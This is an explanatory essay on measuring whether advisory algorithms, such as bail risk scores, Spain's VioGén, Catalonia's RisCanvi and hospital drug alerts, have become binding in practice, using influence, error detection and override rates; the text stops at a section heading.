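# How to tell whether an advisory algorithm has become binding in practice

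## What it means for advice to become binding, and why agreement does not show it

An advisory algorithm gives a score or a recommendation to a person who has the formal power to decide otherwise. Judges consult such tools when they set bail, doctors when they order tests, loan officers when they review applications, and child-welfare staff when they screen calls about children at risk (the best-known case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania). The rules in each place name a human as the decider, but in practice that person may weigh the advice, ignore it, or approve whatever the tool recommends. Whether the law counts the result as an automated decision is a separate question with its own tests.

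A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and finds a score of 71 out of 100, the word "investigate", and a file with payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter from an employer. She reads as much of the file as she likes, then either opens an investigation or pays the claim. The score is the tool's prediction, here of how likely the claim is to contain a false statement. The recommendation is the action that the tool or the office's rules attach to the score. The office has set its threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes, at 60, so a claim with a score of 59 would have arrived with the word "pay". If the caseworker pays this claim, she overrides the recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that caseworkers override.

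Advice has become binding in practice when the recommendation settles the decision almost regardless of what else is in the file, even though the rules still call it advice. Counting how often decisions match recommendations does not show whether this has happened. If a caseworker has followed 97 of the last 100 recommendations she received, that count does not establish either that she approves them automatically or that the tool is excellent.

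### Why a worker may agree with a tool

A decision-maker who agrees with the tool may have read the file and reached the same answer by herself, in which case the advice did not affect her decision. Or she may have looked at the tool's track record, decided that it predicts better than she does, and made it her policy to follow it. She can do this without liking the tool. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, and points out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available.

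Fear of blame produces the same behaviour for a different reason. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and the defendant then commits a crime that makes the news, the judge is in more trouble than one who made the same mistake with the tool's backing. Lack of time is another reason. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the motives other than trust that can lead people to rely on a system. It is unclear how much scarcity matters. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the evidence from settings short of resources as mixed, with some researchers finding that people there rely too heavily on recommendations.

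Reliance on advice can also become a habit. A worker may have checked every recommendation in her first month and almost none in her twelfth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the habituation effect as the difference in outcomes between people who have had the tool's help on every decision so far and people who are getting it for the first time now. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in the paper's review, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

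These motives also mix within a single decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system, and that they can scrutinize a system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A caseworker whose first impression of a file matches the tool's recommendation may stop reading there, in which case her agreement results partly from her own judgment and partly from the tool's influence.

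A worker's agreement is justified if her own review supports the advice, or if she has good and current reason to think the tool is more accurate. Agreeing out of fear, haste or habit meets neither condition. Any of these reasons, good or bad, can lead a worker to agree 97 times in 100, and an auditor who has only the log of recommendations and decisions cannot tell which one applied. To find out more, the auditor has to ask separate questions about influence, errors, and what happens when the tool changes.

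### Does the advice move the decision?

The first question is what the same person would have decided on the same case if the screen had shown the other recommendation. D(1) is her decision if the tool recommends an investigation, and D(0) is her decision if it recommends payment. Each takes the value 1 if she investigates and 0 if she pays. Statisticians call these potential decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models a person's response to recommendations in much this way, describing it by whether the person complies with the algorithm and what the person would decide without a recommendation.

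For any one claim there are four possibilities. The caseworker investigates whatever the tool recommends, pays whatever it recommends, does what it recommends, or does the reverse. Influence is the difference that the recommendation makes on average:

Influence = P(D(1) = 1) − P(D(0) = 1)

The tool's influence equals the share of cases in which the decision-maker would follow its recommendation, whichever it was, minus the share in which she would do the opposite. Influence is 0 if the recommendation never affects her decision and 1 if she would always follow it. Advice that is binding in practice has an influence close to 1.

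Two offices can each agree with their tool in 97 of 100 cases, and have identical logs, even though the tool influences only one of them. In the first, the staff would have made the same decisions if the tool had recommended the opposite, so influence is 0. In the second, the staff would have switched in all 97 cases if the tool had switched, so influence is 0.97. Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions in a similar way, though they compare a visible recommendation with a hidden one. Some decisions match the tool's output whether or not the person sees it (always aligned), some never match it, some match it only when the person sees it (yielding), and a few match it only when the person does not (contrarian). Agreement with a visible recommendation includes both always-aligned and yielding decisions, and an ordinary log does not show how many there are of each.

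A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much decisions can agree with an algorithm's advice even when the judge does not see it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied bail hearings in which court clerks calculated a risk score for every arrested person but printed it for the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. In the 1,891 cases of their preliminary data, harsher decisions went with higher scores whether or not the judge saw the score. The judge released people on a signature, without cash bail, in 705 of 948 cases with the printout (74.4%) and 705 of 943 without it (74.8%). Someone who looked only at the hearings with a printout would have seen the same link between scores and decisions, and might well have attributed it to the tool.

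The printout could have changed some decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions where the two differed. But an average effect near zero can hide changes that cancel out, and Imai and colleagues saw suggestive signs of more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated risky. The trial also hid recommendations rather than reversing them. A judge who already agrees with the tool will not react when the printout disappears, but might still have gone along with the opposite printout. The trial shows that agreement can arise without the advice, but it does not directly measure P(D(1) = 1) − P(D(0) = 1).

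Nobody can observe both D(1) and D(0) for the same person and the same claim, so estimating influence requires comparing groups of cases that are alike except for the recommendation. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways.

### Do reviewers catch its errors?

High influence is no scandal if the tool is good and the reviewers step in when it fails. The second question is therefore whether overrides fall in the right places:

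Error detection = P(override | advice wrong) − P(override | advice right)

The override rate for wrong recommendations has to be compared with the rate for right ones, because a worker who overrides 40% of both is not telling them apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

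The override rate is a poor substitute for this measure because reviewers with the same rate can produce very different results. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Careful reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly reverse 18 of the 900 correct answers. They have overridden 78 recommendations, or 7.8%, and since reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, they end with 900 + 60 − 18 = 942 correct decisions. If somebody instead overrides 78 recommendations at random, about 8 will be errors and about 70 will be correct answers, leaving about 838 correct decisions. More than 100 people get a different result even though the override rate is the same.

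| 1,000 cases | Tool right | Errors caught | Correct answers reversed | Override rate | Right in the end | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 900 | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 7.8% | 942 | 0.58 |
| Random overriding | 900 | about 8 of 100 | about 70 of 900 | 7.8% | about 838 | 0 |
| Careful review of a better tool | 990 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 0.8% | 994 | 0.60 |
| The same, but with 2% of correct answers reversed | 990 | 6 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | 2.6% | about 976 | 0.58 |

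In the third row, the tool is right 990 times in 1,000. The reviewers still catch six of every ten errors, so their review is as real as before, but there are only ten errors to catch. They override eight recommendations, or 0.8%. An outsider who saw only that rate would probably suspect that the reviewers were rubber-stamping the recommendations.

That row generously assumes that reviewers reverse only 0.2% of correct answers, against 2% in the first row. If they had kept reversing 2%, the result would be the fourth row, which has a higher override rate, the same error detection as the careful reviewers in the first row, and 976 correct decisions, about 14 fewer than the tool would make alone. In general, let q be the tool's accuracy, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct answers that they reverse. The override rate is (1 − q)c + qf, and the change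 in accuracy is (1 − q)c − qf. Because the first is the sum of two quantities and the second is their difference, knowing one gives little information about the other. As q rises, reviewers have to reverse a much smaller share of correct answers to avoid lowering accuracy.

Accurate tools also make it harder to measure how often an overseer catches errors, because there are fewer errors to count. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports design workshops on overseeing automated decisions such as grading, observes that organisations adopt AI systems only if they are very good at their task, and that this makes errors very difficult for an overseer to detect. Anyone assessing the overseer has the same difficulty. If the overseer catches 60 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 50% to 70%. If the overseer catches six of 10,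 the interval is about 26% to 88%. The example also assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every case, which is rarely true in offices.

### Does reliance follow the tool's reliability?

A reviewer could have an influence of 1 and an error detection of 0 and still be behaving sensibly. If she has only the information the tool has already used, with no interview, phone call or outside document to add to it, she can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. According to Schemmer and colleagues, when errors are random and undetectable, a person who cares about accuracy should always follow the tool if it is better on average than she is, and never if it is worse. Occasionally overriding a better tool to show independence would only add mistakes.

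How this reviewer responds when the tool's accuracy changes can show whether she follows it as a considered policy or by reflex, which the first two measures cannot show. Suppose her unaided judgment is right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time. She should follow the tool. If its accuracy drops to 70%, because a new population of claimants arrives or a data source breaks, she should stop. Someone who defers out of habit carries on. Responsiveness to reliability is whether reviewers rely less on a tool when it becomes less accurate and more when it improves.

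The test is fair only if the reviewer has reason to react to the fall in the algorithm's accuracy and can learn about it. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, a reviewer who is 80% accurate herself has no reason to change how she uses the algorithm, so her failure to react isn't evidence against her. If the office publishes no error rates and she never hears how her cases turned out, she may keep deferring because she lacks information, which is the office's fault. Whoever is at fault, her deference is no longer warranted, because the reason for it is out of date.

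Two of Wang and Baiocchi's stylised models of how reliance grows show the difference between automation bias and calibrated reliance. In both, people start by yielding to the tool at some initial rate, which then drifts as they get used to it. Automation bias in general means following automated advice despite available information that shows it is wrong. In their model of it, the drift is the same whatever the tool's accuracy. For calibrated reliance, they multiply the drift by (2 × accuracy − 1), which is zero for a tool no better than a coin toss. If the initial rate is 0.3, the possible growth is 0.5 and the tool is right 90% of the time, the biased group ends up yielding in 80% of decisions and the calibrated group in 70%, so an observer would struggle to tell which group is which. With a tool that is right 60% of the time, the figures are 80% and 40%.

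### Answer, advice, answer again

Psychologists have a standard way to get at part of this in the laboratory. They call it the judge-advisor system, where "judge" means only the person who decides. The participant answers a question alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. The first answer stands in for what the person would have done without help, which an office log almost never contains. For a yes-or-no question, Schemmer and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

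| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |

From these they compute how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. They tried the method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, people who had been wrong switched to right advice 29.6% of the time, and people who had been right resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time.

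Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But participants who resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time still gave in to it 28.1% of the time, and they gave in to right advice 29.6% of the time. With standard errors of about 3 points on each rate, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the figures suggest that participants mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations the gap was wider, at 38.9% for right advice against 30.6% for wrong advice. As with override rates, a high rate of resisting wrong advice does not by itself show that people can tell good advice from bad, because they may be resisting most advice of either kind.

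The table deliberately omits every case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. If a person answers "fake", the AI answers "fake" and the person repeats "fake", an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or ignored it. Reliance therefore cannot be inferred in these cases, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) state in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Older scoring methods count such cases as reliance anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about 10 counted a wrong first answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer as over-reliance, although the person may never have considered the advice.

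The gap grows as the worker and the tool become more accurate. If each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer in 82% of cases (both right in 81%, both wrong in 1%). The method can detect reliance only in the other 18%, so it misses any case in which the match made the worker stop checking.

Using the method in a workplace raises two further problems. Asking for a first answer makes people review the case, when the question is whether they would review it unprompted. The first answer also may not stay independent for long. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue with a tool, one version of which they had trained on data with too many dengue cases. They noticed that repeated use of the tool could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. In addition, the participants in 20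 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were lay people rather than professionals in the relevant field.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build on the restriction to disagreements by defining a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare what the person earned with what a perfectly rational decider would have earned given the same two answers and case information. They then divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

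Suppose a worker and a tool disagree on 100 cases, the tool is right in 70 of them, and the files contain enough information for an ideal reader to tell which 70. A worker who follows the tool in 70 cases picked at random relies on it exactly as often as the ideal reader would, but she will be right in only about 58 cases. She would have been right in 70 if she had always followed the tool, and in all 100 if she had read the files properly. Her reliance loss is zero, and the whole shortfall of 42 cases is discrimination loss.

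Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and people did follow the AI more often than was ideal. But correcting how often they followed it would have helped very little, because most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker who had its answers would have gained only slightly from seeing theirs too. People in that position lose almost nothing by always following the tool, as long as it stays that good.

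### When going against the advice raises the price of a mistake

All these measures treat a recommendation as information, but it can also change what the decision-maker stands to lose. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who must detain or release a defendant. Detaining someone who would have behaved well carries a loss of, say, 1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear carries a larger loss of, say, 4. A judge who minimises expected loss releases the defendant whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

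The cut-off changes if there is an extra penalty only for mistakes made against the advice. If the tool recommended detention, the judge released the defendant and things went badly, the judge bears an extra penalty of 5, in the form of an audit, a headline or regret. (Including regret draws on psychological research, which finds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains when they measure both from a reference point, here the recommended action.) After a recommendation to detain, the cut-off becomes 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% after reading the file and considering the recommendation would have released the defendant without the penalty, but now detains. The recommendation has changed the judge's estimate of the risk, which is what advice is for, but it has also lowered the level of risk the judge will tolerate.

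McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher penalty never reduces adherence and never improves decisions from society's point of view, because it discourages judges from using what they privately know. In some settings the result is worse than having no tool, but the size of the harm varies. In their simplest example, the judge and the tool each hold one independent piece of evidence about the defendant. With the costs above, the average loss per case is 0.40 without the tool and 0.20 with it. The penalty of 5 raises the loss with the tool to about 0.21, and even an unlimited penalty raises it only to 0.225, which is still lower than the loss without the tool.

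The model complicates the second of the three questions. A judge may spot an error and let it stand because correcting it is too dangerous. If error detection is measured by overrides, it would then appear low even in a court full of perceptive judges. Better training would not raise it, but removing the penalty for overriding might.

If an advisory tool deteriorates until its recommendations carry no information, and the judge knows this, a judge moved only by evidence would make the same decision whichever recommendation it gave. The tool would then have no influence. But if the judge still faces a penalty for departing from the recommendation, a judge who puts a defendant's risk at 15% follows it, whether it is to release or detain.

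## How often people override the algorithm

Most offices can compute an override rate from records they already keep. The trouble lies mostly in deciding which cases belong in the denominator.

Suppose the benefits office closes 1,000 claims in a month and logs 40 overrides, a rate of 4%. For 200 of those claims, the tool produced no score because the claimants had no history. In another 300, a regulation required the caseworker to investigate regardless of what the tool recommended. That leaves 500 claims in which the caseworker had a recommendation and was free to reject it, and the override rate among those is 8%.

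Defaults distort the figure further. Suppose the software automatically follows the recommendation on any claim left untouched for five days, and that this happened to 350 of the 500 claims. The log counts all 350 as agreement. Caseworkers opened the other 150 and overrode the recommendation in 40 of them, or 27%. The 350 unopened claims still matter, because the recommendation clearly settled them. But the overall override rate of 8% combines claims that nobody opened with claims that caseworkers did open, so it doesn't describe either group accurately.

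Supervisors also affect the override rate. If caseworkers proposed departing from the tool's advice in 60 of the 500 claims and a supervisor refused 20 of those requests, the caseworkers disagreed with the tool in 12% of claims and the office did so in 8%. Neither figure includes claims where a caseworker disagreed but did not think it was worth spending twenty minutes on the request form.

Some overrides happen after the log has recorded agreement. Many hospitals have software that warns doctors when they order a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a change in how its researchers counted overrides of these warnings. In earlier work, they had counted an override only when the doctor left the order as it was, so a doctor who withdrew the order and later entered it again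 was counted as accepting the advice. After noticing that many doctors did this, the researchers began to count an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override too.

### Why the rate needs a direction

Suppose that, of the 500 claims, 400 arrived with the word "pay" and 100 with the word "investigate", and that all 40 overrides turned a "pay" into an investigation. Caseworkers then overrode 10% of the lenient recommendations and none of the severe ones. The overall rate of 8% suggests that staff use their discretion, which is true, but no use at all to the 100 people whom the tool flagged. For them the advice may well be binding. (It may also be that all 100 deserved an investigation, which the rate cannot settle.)

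Fear of blame would lead people to override mostly in one direction, and so would a rule that permits changes only in that direction. Recommendations in each direction therefore need their own override rate, which is the number overridden divided by the number made.

### VioGén

Police who use Spain's VioGén system may raise the risk level it assigns but may not lower it, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an auditing group that had no access to the Interior Ministry's code or data. The ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a form, which since 2019 has had 35 indicators to mark as present or absent, and a weighted sum places the case at one of five levels: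 unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme.

The ministry's own account is less restrictive. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a monograph the ministry published, says that in the last step of an assessment the officer sees a summary of her answers with the automatic result and states whether she agrees. If she disagrees, she can assign the level she thinks more appropriate and give her reasons. The passage does not mention a bar on lowering the level. It says that officers' agreement with the automatic result is usually around 95%.

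That number is widely cited, but it seems to rest on a single measurement. The monograph takes it from a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona, whom it also lists among its own collaborators, so the figure comes from someone close to the system. Eticas cites the same study, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* relies on a 2014 study that is evidently the same one. The figure is a share of assessments, but Eticas at one point restates it as 95% of officers leaving the score unchanged, and infers that they are delegating their agency to the system. The same figure could result if every officer changed one result in twenty, or if one officer in ten changed half of them and the rest changed none.

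If the one-way rule already applied in 2014, all of the remaining 5% were increases, and some of the 95% was disagreement that officers had no means of recording. Of the 69,469 active cases in 2021, about 45% were rated "unappreciated", 42% "low", 12% "medium" and less than 1% above that. Officers therefore had room to raise the level in nearly every case. More than half of the cases were above the lowest level, so an officer might also have wanted to lower them, and the log would have recorded her as agreeing.

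According to Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, the reason for the rule is that the people who run VioGén accept many false alarms to avoid leaving a woman at risk without protection, and police protection barely affects the rights of the man she has reported. The same risk level would be a much more doubtful basis for a judge's order against him. Martínez Garay and the other contributors found no sign that judges generally use it that way, but they expect this use to grow.

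Raising a level also creates more work for the police. A woman rated "unappreciated" gets roughly the same treatment as anyone else who files a complaint. At "low" the police telephone her from time to time, and at "medium" they must also send occasional patrols past her home and workplace. In a short-staffed station, the extra work for colleagues is a reason for an officer to leave the result alone. Eticas passes on an observation that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures.

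The override rate also misses any judgment officers exercise before the score appears. One indicator in the 2018 form is "exaggerated and irrational" jealousy, and somebody has to decide what counts. An officer who believes that a woman is in danger can produce a high score by marking the borderline items as present. The officer then has no reason to override the score, so the rate doesn't show how much the officer's judgment shaped it.

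The 95% figure is unreliable as VioGén's present rate because the system has changed. The ministry introduced new forms in 2016 and 2019, and the 2019 form included a separate scale for homicide risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (January 2025) reported that the government had announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about how well it worked.

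### RisCanvi

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes the procedure. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings, and the program computes a risk level for five outcomes, including violent reoffending, self-harm and breaking the terms of a furlough. Staff screen prisoners with a 10-item version, then apply the full 43 items to violent offenders and anyone the short version rates as high risk. As of 2022 the tool affected about 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024).

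About 750 people work with RisCanvi, including about 100 "validators" who decide whether the computed level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official responsible for rehabilitation in the Catalan administration, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is his estimate from an interview, with no count of cases, no time period and no breakdown of how often validators raised or lowered the level.

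Camps's 95% also covers only the risk level RisCanvi assigns, and the decision that matters to a prisoner comes later. Camps stressed that a low score does not mean release and a high score does not prevent it. Staff could accept every computed level and still depart from what it suggests whenever they consider a furlough. In VioGén, by contrast, each level comes with protective measures, so accepting the level largely determines what the police must do. To find out whether RisCanvi is binding on liberty, we would need the rate at which furlough and parole decisions go against the level.

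The official audit does not report how often staff override the algorithm either. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) compared the algorithm's output with what prisoners later did, and explicitly excluded the protocol that staff follow after getting a result. The full version of the algorithm had labelled as high-risk 28% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and 10% of those who did not.

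Those error rates do allow a rough check on the validators. Take the audit's approximate figure of 5% for how often the predicted events happen. Among 1,000 assessments, about 36 people would reoffend violently without having had a high-risk label, and about 94 would have the label and not reoffend, which makes 130 predictions that turned out wrong. Validators who change 5% of results change 50. Even if every one of those changes had landed on a wrong prediction, they would have corrected only 38% of them. In the notation of the previous section, where q is the tool's accuracy and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, an override rate of r means that

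c ≤ r / (1 − q)

This is an upper limit, and the true share is probably well below it. The calculation is crude because it combines an official's estimate with an audit from later years. Nobody could have recognised all 130 from the files, because a prediction can be wrong even when nothing in the file suggests it. But the calculation does show that RisCanvi is not accurate enough for accuracy alone to explain 95% agreement.

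It also matters whether staff depart from high scores or from low ones. Martínez Garay finds the tool fairly good at identifying people who pose little risk and much weaker at identifying those who pose a high one. According to Martínez Garay, the people in charge of the tool sensibly conclude that a low score should ease a prisoner's conditions but a high score should not automatically tighten them. Staff who worked on that principle would depart from high scores far more often than from low ones. Prosecutors, by contrast, tend to give high and medium scores great weight when a court reviews the decision. The single figure of 95% is consistent with either attitude among the validators.

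The Catalan newspaper Ara reported in February 2025 on a study in which about four in five prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid RisCanvi assessment. The Catalan government was then planning to update the algorithm during 2025. Dribia Data Research had recommended a newer machine-learning model, or at least a review of the cut-offs, along with a report on accuracy and bias every six months. Such a report could easily include a count of overrides in each direction.

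The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to set aside their own judgment because of automation bias. That may be right. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit of RisCanvi that drew on interviews with prisoners and staff, found that professionals often do not fully understand how the tool works, which makes informed disagreement harder. But neither 95% figure comes with a count of the cases where staff had information showing the tool was wrong.

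### Hospital alerts, which doctors mostly ignore

Drug-safety warnings are at the other extreme and are clearly not binding in practice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Part of the difference from the Spanish systems comes from how overrides are counted. VioGén assigns a risk level to every woman who files a complaint, including the many it places at the lowest level, while alert software displays something only when it detects a problem. Suppose doctors write 2,000 prescriptions, 100 of which trigger an alert, and override 93 of those alerts. The override rate is 93%. If the absence of an alert counted as a recommendation to go ahead, the same doctors would have followed the software in 1,907 of 2,000 cases, or 95%.

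The Spanish figures include no check of whether individual overrides were justified, but medicine has a tradition of such checks. Reviewers go back to the patient's chart and apply written criteria. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a review of this kind for drugs that can harm the kidneys. The researchers drew 300 overridden warnings, 200 from the prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. One researcher extracted the relevant facts from each chart, an attending physician reviewed the case, and a third person helped resolve disagreements. The reviewers knew that frequent overriders might be in the sample but did not know any individual's rate. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Because two-thirds of the sample came from the most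 frequent overriders, an analyst would have to reweight the results before applying them to all overrides.

Across the 23 studies in the systematic review, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. The spread is wide even within one kind of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
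| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

In every study, doctors overrode more than half of the drug interaction alerts, but reviewers approved of nearly all the overrides in one study and none in another. Disagreement among the reviewers probably explains little of this difference, since kappa, a measure of their agreement, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. If we know only that a hospital's doctors overrode most of their interaction alerts, we can infer very little about whether they were right to.

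A high share of appropriate overrides is weaker evidence of judgment than it looks. In one study in the review, by Wong and colleagues, doctors overrode 93.0% of dose alerts, and a clinical pharmacist and a research assistant judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. If 88.8% of all the alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who dismissed 93% of them at random, without reading any, would have the same share of appropriate overrides.

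The published percentages don't show whether doctors were right to accept the other 7% of alerts. Out of 1,000 such alerts, doctors overrode 930, about 826 of them appropriately and 104 not, and accepted 70. If all 70 were good warnings, the doctors overrode every bad warning and 104 of 174 good ones. Error detection, the override rate for bad warnings minus the rate for good ones, is then 0.40. If all 70 were bad warnings, the doctors overrode 826 of 896 bad ones and all 104 good ones, and error detection is −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Reviewers therefore have to judge the accepted alerts as well. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* sampled both accepted and overridden alerts, though only from 20 types that doctors often overrode. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*,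 set out to assess whether the software should have displayed each alert, as well as whether the override was appropriate. If most alerts should never have appeared, a high override rate is mainly evidence about the software.

Low override rates call for the same caution. In the previous section's 1,000-case example, careful reviewers of a very accurate tool overrode only 0.8% of its recommendations.

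### What the rate can rule out

Influence is the share of cases in which the decision would have followed the recommendation whichever way it pointed. The decision agrees with the recommendation in all of those cases, so influence can be at most 1 minus the override rate. For Wong and colleagues' dose alerts, this limit is 0.07, which is low enough to show that the alerts were not binding. For VioGén in 2014, it is about 0.95, which is consistent with almost any level of influence.

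The upper limit on a tool's influence can also be far above its actual influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, reports that decisions in the Dane County bail trial followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. From that figure alone, influence could have been as high as 0.7, but hiding the printout made almost no difference to how often the judge released people without cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that little is known about when overrides improve decisions, but they take the evidence from courts, including frequent overrides, to suggest that judges do not over-rely on these tools. That holds on average, but a court could still override 30% of recommendations overall and never override one to detain.

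Override rates can also help choose which offices to examine. If police stations use the same form on similar cases and one changes 15% of results while another changes none, someone should find out why. In a small office, though, a lack of overrides may be due to chance. A station that handles 60 cases and has a true override rate of 5% will show no overrides about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60), so about five in 100 such stations would wrongly appear to be rubber-stamping results. Even a zero that isn't due to chance may have an innocent explanation, such as a supervisor who discusses the answers with officers before they submit the form.

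An analyst cannot use an override rate, however carefully defined, to distinguish workers who checked the algorithm's output and agreed from workers who did not check. The modest uses described above require a separate override rate for each direction, which the two Spanish systems do not provide.

| System | Share overridden | Toward more severity or protection | Toward less | Where the figure comes from |
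|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, risk level | About 5% | About 5%, if the one-way rule already applied | None, under the same rule | Zurita Bayona's 2014 study |
| RisCanvi, risk level | 5% or less | Not reported | Not reported | A Catalan official's estimate |
| Dane County, bail | About 30% | The smaller part | The larger part | Field trial |
| Dose alerts | 93.0% | Not counted, since the software only warns | 93.0% | Wong and colleagues |
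| Drug-interaction alerts | 56.3%–95.6% | Not counted | 56.3%–95.6% | Studies in the systematic review |

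## Whether overrides improve decisions

Evaluators need to know what happened afterwards to judge whether people were right to override the tool. If a caseworker overrides it because the file contains information the tool never received, she should make better decisions on those claims than the tool would have. If she doesn't, her overrides aren't correcting the tool's errors.

The hospital reviewers in the previous section graded overrides by checking charts against written criteria. Economists mostly grade them by outcomes, such as whether a released defendant came back to court or a new employee stayed in the job. This avoids arguments about whether an override was reasonable, but outcomes tend to be missing for the cases needed to tell whether overrides improved decisions.

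### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800 of them. A tool set to release 800 would have picked 700 of the same people. That leaves 100 whom only the judge released and 100 whom only the tool would have released. Of the 700, 91 miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends, and so do 25 of the 100 whom only the judge released. The judge's misconduct rate is 116 out of 800, or 14.5%.

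The tool's rate depends on how the other 100 would have behaved if released, but they spent the period in jail. If 10 of them would have misbehaved, the tool's rate is 101 out of 800, or 12.6%, and the judge made things worse. If 40 would have, the tool's rate is 16.4% and the judge made things better. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for some decisions, here the decisions to release.

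A judge may have detained someone because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made at the police station. The detained people, if released, might therefore have behaved differently from released people with the same score. If we assume they would have behaved the same, we assume that the judge has no such knowledge, which is what we wanted to test.

### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

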